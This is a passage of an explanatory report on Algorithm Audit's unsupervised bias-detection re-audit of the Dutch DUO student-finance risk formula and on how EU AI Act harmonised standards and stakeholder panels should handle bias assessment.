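DUO had Statistics Netherlands link the student records to data on origin in a secure environment and return only totals. The statistics office rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit received totals for 1,401 groups and never saw an individual student's origin. This seems a good model for public bodies, though the figures arrived almost a year after the first news reports. Many companies have no such data.

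### Searching without ethnicity data

Unsupervised bias detection, which the team also used on the disinformation classifier, needs no demographic data. Algorithm Audit's tool uses Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering (HBAC), a method that Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published in 2021 for recommendation systems. For the DUO data it works as follows.

1. The user chooses a bias metric. Here it is 1 for a student labelled high risk and 0 for anyone else.
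2. The program sets aside 20% of the students for testing and puts the rest in a single cluster.
3. It picks the cluster in which the metric has the highest standard deviation. For a yes-or-no metric this is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share labelled high risk, so the program picks the cluster where the share is closest to half.
4. It splits that cluster in two according to the students' characteristics. For categories such as education type it uses k-modes, which gives each new cluster a typical profile and assigns each student to the profile with the fewest mismatches.
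5. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has an average no lower than the original cluster's. The second condition always holds, because the original average lies between the other two, so the minimum size does the real work.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it can make no more splits of the required size.
7. It assigns the students it had set aside to the nearest cluster and tests whether the metric differs between each cluster and everyone outside it.

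The original method had no detailed procedure for the last step. Holstege and colleagues added one and tested it 1,000 times on artificial data, using 1,000 observations in five clusters. When they gave every cluster the same true average, the program still found substantial differences in the data it had used to form the clusters. These differences disappeared in the data it had set aside.

Testing several clusters is another source of false positives. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of five tests uses a 1% threshold. In the simulations, the correction reduced the false-positive rate from far above 5% to no higher than 5%, but it also made the program miss more real differences.

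The simulations revealed another problem for demographic parity, the metric used for DUO. Holstege and colleagues trained a model to predict an outcome that was equally common in every cluster. Its predictions still varied between clusters because they depended on people's characteristics, and an ordinary test often reported a significant difference. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the true outcomes many times to measure how much the predictions vary between clusters when there is nothing to predict. The user has to decide whether such differences count as bias, since a student whom DUO visits because of a meaningless pattern might reasonably think they do.

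The tool is available as an open-source Python package and as a web application for people who do not program.

### The re-audit of the 2014 data

Holstege and colleagues applied the method to 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out the 34,050 whose risk category was unknown. They gave the program each student's education type, age group and distance to parents, and it produced three clusters. They then used the totals from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

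| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | All at university, usually far from parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Often in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often in vocational education and close to parents |

All three clusters differed significantly from the rest in the test data. The difference was about 35 percentage points for cluster 3 but only about 2 for cluster 2. With tens of thousands of students, even a difference that small can be statistically significant. In the 2019 data the program found two clusters. In the first, 17% of students were labelled high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the second, the figures were 46% and 36%.

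The match between the last two percentages in each row is less impressive than it looks, because the two come from different sources. DUO's formula computed the risk label almost entirely from education, age and distance, and HBAC formed its clusters from the same three characteristics, so it is unsurprising that the clusters differed in risk. Anyone with the formula could have seen that it gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents. The link to migration background came from the outside data, which the tool is meant to do without.

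Without those data, an auditor would have seen a cluster of mostly vocational students living close to their parents and would have had to suspect a connection with origin. Someone in the Netherlands probably would have suspected it. Dijkgraaf's letter mentions that children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average. With a less familiar proxy, such as the SIM card type in the earlier advice, the auditor might see the cluster but miss the connection.

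The clusters are also an imprecise proxy for students with a non-European background. The estimates imply that only about a third of these students who were scored were in cluster 3, while about half were in cluster 2. Cluster membership also depends on the settings. Algorithm Audit published a first run in May 2024 that used a minimum cluster size of 25,000. The highest-risk cluster in that run contained only students from the upper vocational track. It left out the lowest track, where the multiplier and the share of students with a non-European background were both highest.

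Holstege and colleagues call the tool a starting point for human judgement. The re-audit supports that claim, since the tool flagged a group that deserved a closer look. But the re-audit was a single test, on a case where the researchers already knew there was a disparity, so it cannot show how often the tool would miss such a group elsewhere or flag a harmless difference. The tool would probably be more useful for a model with dozens of variables, where nobody could find the pattern by reading a table.

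The re-audit also examined only the algorithm's label. Algorithm Audit notes that the metric could instead be "selected for a check", which would include the decisions of DUO's staff. But staff had used whether a student lived with relatives and how crowded the home was, and neither was among the three characteristics in the re-audit.

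## How technical standards under the EU AI Act should treat bias

The AI Act probably would not have applied to DUO's formula. For systems the Act does cover, a technical standard may influence which metric an organisation uses and how it judges a gap between groups. Parie and his colleagues welcome such standards, but they do not want technical experts alone to decide which differences in treatment are fair.

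### From a request to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the European Commission's request, that explains how to meet a legal requirement. JTC 21 is responsible for the AI Act's harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, set up this joint committee in June 2021. Their members are national standards institutes, such as NEN in the Netherlands, through which experts join the committee.

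In February 2026 the European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Experts in JTC 21 draft the text. Commission officials attend and advise, but do not draft or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC invite public comments on the draft through the national institutes, a stage called the public enquiry. The institutes also vote on the text.
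4. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation creates a legal presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's guidance explains that the burden of disproving this falls on the authorities. Providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance some other way.

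### What Article 10 asks of providers

Article 10 of the Act governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also consider the setting in which people will use the system.

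Article 10 does not specify a metric or a maximum gap between groups. A provider could conclude that its data are "sufficiently representative" and still not know whether a 10-point difference between two groups is acceptable.

JTC 21's draft on bias covers bias from design choices in the algorithm as well as from data, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European trade union confederation ETUC publishes for the committee's inclusiveness group. But the draft addresses only bias that the provider or the user organisation did not intend. DUO, for example, meant to give vocational students more points, but presumably did not mean to single out students with a non-European background. If a standard treated the points as an intended specification, it could leave out the choice that produced much of the gap.

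### Where the standards stand

JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. EU lawmakers responded by postponing the Act's high-risk rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amending law in late June 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

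| Subject | Standard ("prEN" marks a draft) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development; the drafters had aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, with the same June target |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; the drafters finished a version in December 2025 for the Commission to review before the public enquiry |

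In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the three drafts as under development. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, also lists every requested standard as under development except the one on quality management. The Commission announced the citation of that standard on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

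The quality-management standard failed to win enough support from the national institutes in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, and it received 1,288 comments. It still reached the Official Journal nine months later. A bias standard could therefore be ready before December 2027 even if its first vote goes badly, though agreeing on bias will probably be harder than agreeing on quality management.

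### What Parie and his colleagues propose

There is little public record of Parie's own views on standards. In a short statement for StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, he wrote that its funding let him attend four JTC 21 working groups and the meetings of NEN's national committee. He called himself a newcomer to the field and took no position on what the standards should contain. He also discussed technical standards and the AI Act in a podcast with the legal scholar Catalina Goanta, but PubAffairs Bruxelles' announcement of the podcast, *Algorithm audits in the Digital Services Act*, includes none of his remarks.

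In a joint interview with the European AI Fund, Parie, Mohammad and Voogt called the work on harmonised standards promising, but said that technical standards alone cannot fully deal with the normative side of AI. In their view, no simple formula separates differentiation from discrimination. They wanted standards to require stakeholder panels whenever someone assesses AI for bias, and said they were taking part in the Dutch and European working groups to argue for protecting fundamental rights.

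The Commission confirmed in its reply to the Ombudsman that Algorithm Audit participates actively in JTC 21. The effect of its participation is hard to tell, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential and forbid participants to reveal who said what. Working under these rules is in some tension with Voogt's call in 2023 for a debate in democratic view and not behind closed doors, but an organisation that stayed outside would have less chance of changing the text.

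The interview does not set out the whole argument for panels. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Following a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity, so its content has legal consequences.
2. Assessing bias requires value judgements.
3. Standards committees have no mandate to make those judgements for the public.
4. A standard should therefore prescribe who deliberates, and leave the verdict to them.

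### How much the presumption settles

The presumption covers only the AI Act's own requirements. A rejected job applicant could still sue under equality law, and the court would apply the test for indirect discrimination. Most Dutch government algorithms fall outside the presumption.

Within its scope, though, the presumption of conformity is powerful. A supervisory authority with a small staff will look first at providers who did not follow the standard, and few people will take a case to court. The standard may therefore be the last serious check on bias for most people scored by a system.

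In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) describe harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label that lets a product circulate in the EU, as long-established tools for product safety. The AI Act extends these tools to fundamental rights, though it is doubtful that they suit that purpose. A standard for a machine guard also involves a judgement about acceptable risk, but almost everyone agrees that the guard should prevent injuries. There is much less agreement about which inequalities a fraud check may cause, and the answer depends on where the check is used and what the alternatives are.

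### Value judgements in technical drafts

A committee is well placed to specify the technical parts of bias testing, such as how large a sample a tester needs, how to correct for testing many groups at once and what to report. Choosing a metric and deciding how large a gap a provider may leave in place require value judgements. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, examine the limits of standards bodies on this subject, where the central concept is contested.

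The risk-management draft has the same problem. It covers risks to fundamental rights and sets out methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve an "acceptable level of risk", but someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and to whom. The Commission ruled out an existing international standard on AI management partly because its concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

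NTA 8047, NEN's voluntary agreement on profiling algorithms, shows that a standards body can guide testing for bias without giving a verdict. Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026) says the agreement describes a method for investigating indirect discrimination by systems outside the AI Act. Veenman told TNO that demographic parity is one of its minimum requirements. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or revise its approach.

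This rule is useful, and it would have required DUO to justify its figures. It still contains a value judgement, because the working group chose demographic parity over metrics that compare error rates. It also lets the organisation judge its own justification, whereas Parie and his colleagues want a panel to do that. Thirty-five organisations worked on the agreement, but neither TNO nor the government's announcement lists Algorithm Audit among them.

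### Who gave the committee a mandate?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the bodies writing AI standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. It then complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes public and improve the balance of interests.

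The Commission replied that industry's role is central because the work needs technical expertise and because companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, so these groups' share could be as low as 38% if all the others worked for industry. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients, and the Commission has no official figures of its own.

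Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI standards consortium, views JTC 21 more favourably. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, he calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, but he acknowledges heated arguments over participation and governance.

Better balance or openness would improve the committee's work but would not give it a democratic mandate. The experts do not answer to voters, and the national institutes cast the final vote. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to resolve the legal and political questions that the requirements raise.

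Elected lawmakers gave standards bodies their role through EU law, the Commission reviews the resulting standards, and member states or the European Parliament can object after a standard is cited. This authority does not clearly extend to deciding how much unequal treatment is fair. The Commission says it cannot interfere in technical content if the procedure and legal alignment are in order. In its review checklist, it also tells drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements. If they declared a 10-point gap acceptable in a standard, they would come close to interpreting the law.

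Two developments in 2026 address parts of the problem. On 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also signed a memorandum with CEN and CENELEC. FRA says the memorandum provides a basis for cooperation in JTC 21, to which it will contribute research and expertise on rights. That should make it harder for drafters to overlook a problem such as proxy discrimination. The announcement does not mention a vote or veto for the agency, and it does not give people affected by an algorithm any part in judging it.

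### Could a standard require a panel?

If a standards committee should not decide what is fair, it may not be entitled to choose who decides either. A panel's composition affects its verdict. Two engineers, a lawyer and one benefits claimant may judge a fraud check differently from one engineer, a lawyer and two claimants. A committee with no mandate to decide the verdict would therefore have trouble justifying rules on who sits on the panel. The proposal does have some advantage over a fixed threshold, because people who disagree about fairness may still accept a common procedure. But it would be more natural for the legislature to write a mandatory rule on panels.

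The Commission's checklist is a further obstacle to requiring panels, because it calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product's design and properties, not on an operator's competence or resources. Two panels may reach different verdicts on the same system, and a duty to convene one is not a property of the product. The Commission will accept organisational requirements, as its citation of the quality-management standard shows, but the Act explicitly requires a quality-management system and does not require panels. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide interpretation, suggests that providers involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant when they choose measures against risk. This would better support recommending panels in a standard than requiring them.

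Another option is to combine a general standard for the process with thresholds for each sector. Every provider would name the groups it compared, justify its metric and publish the gap, while separate rules for hiring, credit or benefits would define when a gap is too large. Providers would know in advance what to expect, and authorities could compare systems. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, though a sectoral regulator has a better claim to do so than JTC 21. A threshold works best as a trigger for closer examination, as in the Dutch agreement, because the size of a gap alone does not determine whether it is lawful.

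### What panels would cost

Nobody has published a good estimate of the cost of mandatory panels. If five members each spent two days on a case, that would be ten person-days of work, not counting the time needed to prepare the papers and draft the advice. A bank could manage this easily, but a small firm that retrains its model every few months might not. In Rotterdam, it took two months to get from the commission's meeting to an approved text.

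Finding members may be harder than paying them. The closest evidence comes from standardisation, where the Commission pays the European consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for work on standards in all fields. Such organisations still report that long procedures, costs and a lack of skills make it hard to take part. Every provider of a high-risk system would invite the same few groups.

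If providers choose and pay the members, they can leave out people likely to challenge them. This would recreate the problem that Parie and his colleagues see in private auditing. An outside body could appoint them instead, but people would then argue over which groups it recognises, and a system sold in 27 countries may affect different minorities in each. Article 10 also places its duties on the provider, who, unlike the Rotterdam commission, may not know how a particular city will use the system.

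The proposal also doesn't specify whether providers must follow a panel's advice. If the advice is optional, a provider could convene a panel, ignore it and still claim the presumption of conformity. Making the advice binding would give a few unelected people a power that, under the proposal's own reasoning, standards committees should not have. A sensible compromise, and the closest to how algoprudence already works, would be to require providers to publish the advice and give reasons for departing from it. Authorities could then examine the advice and the reasons, and a later panel could explain why it disagreed.
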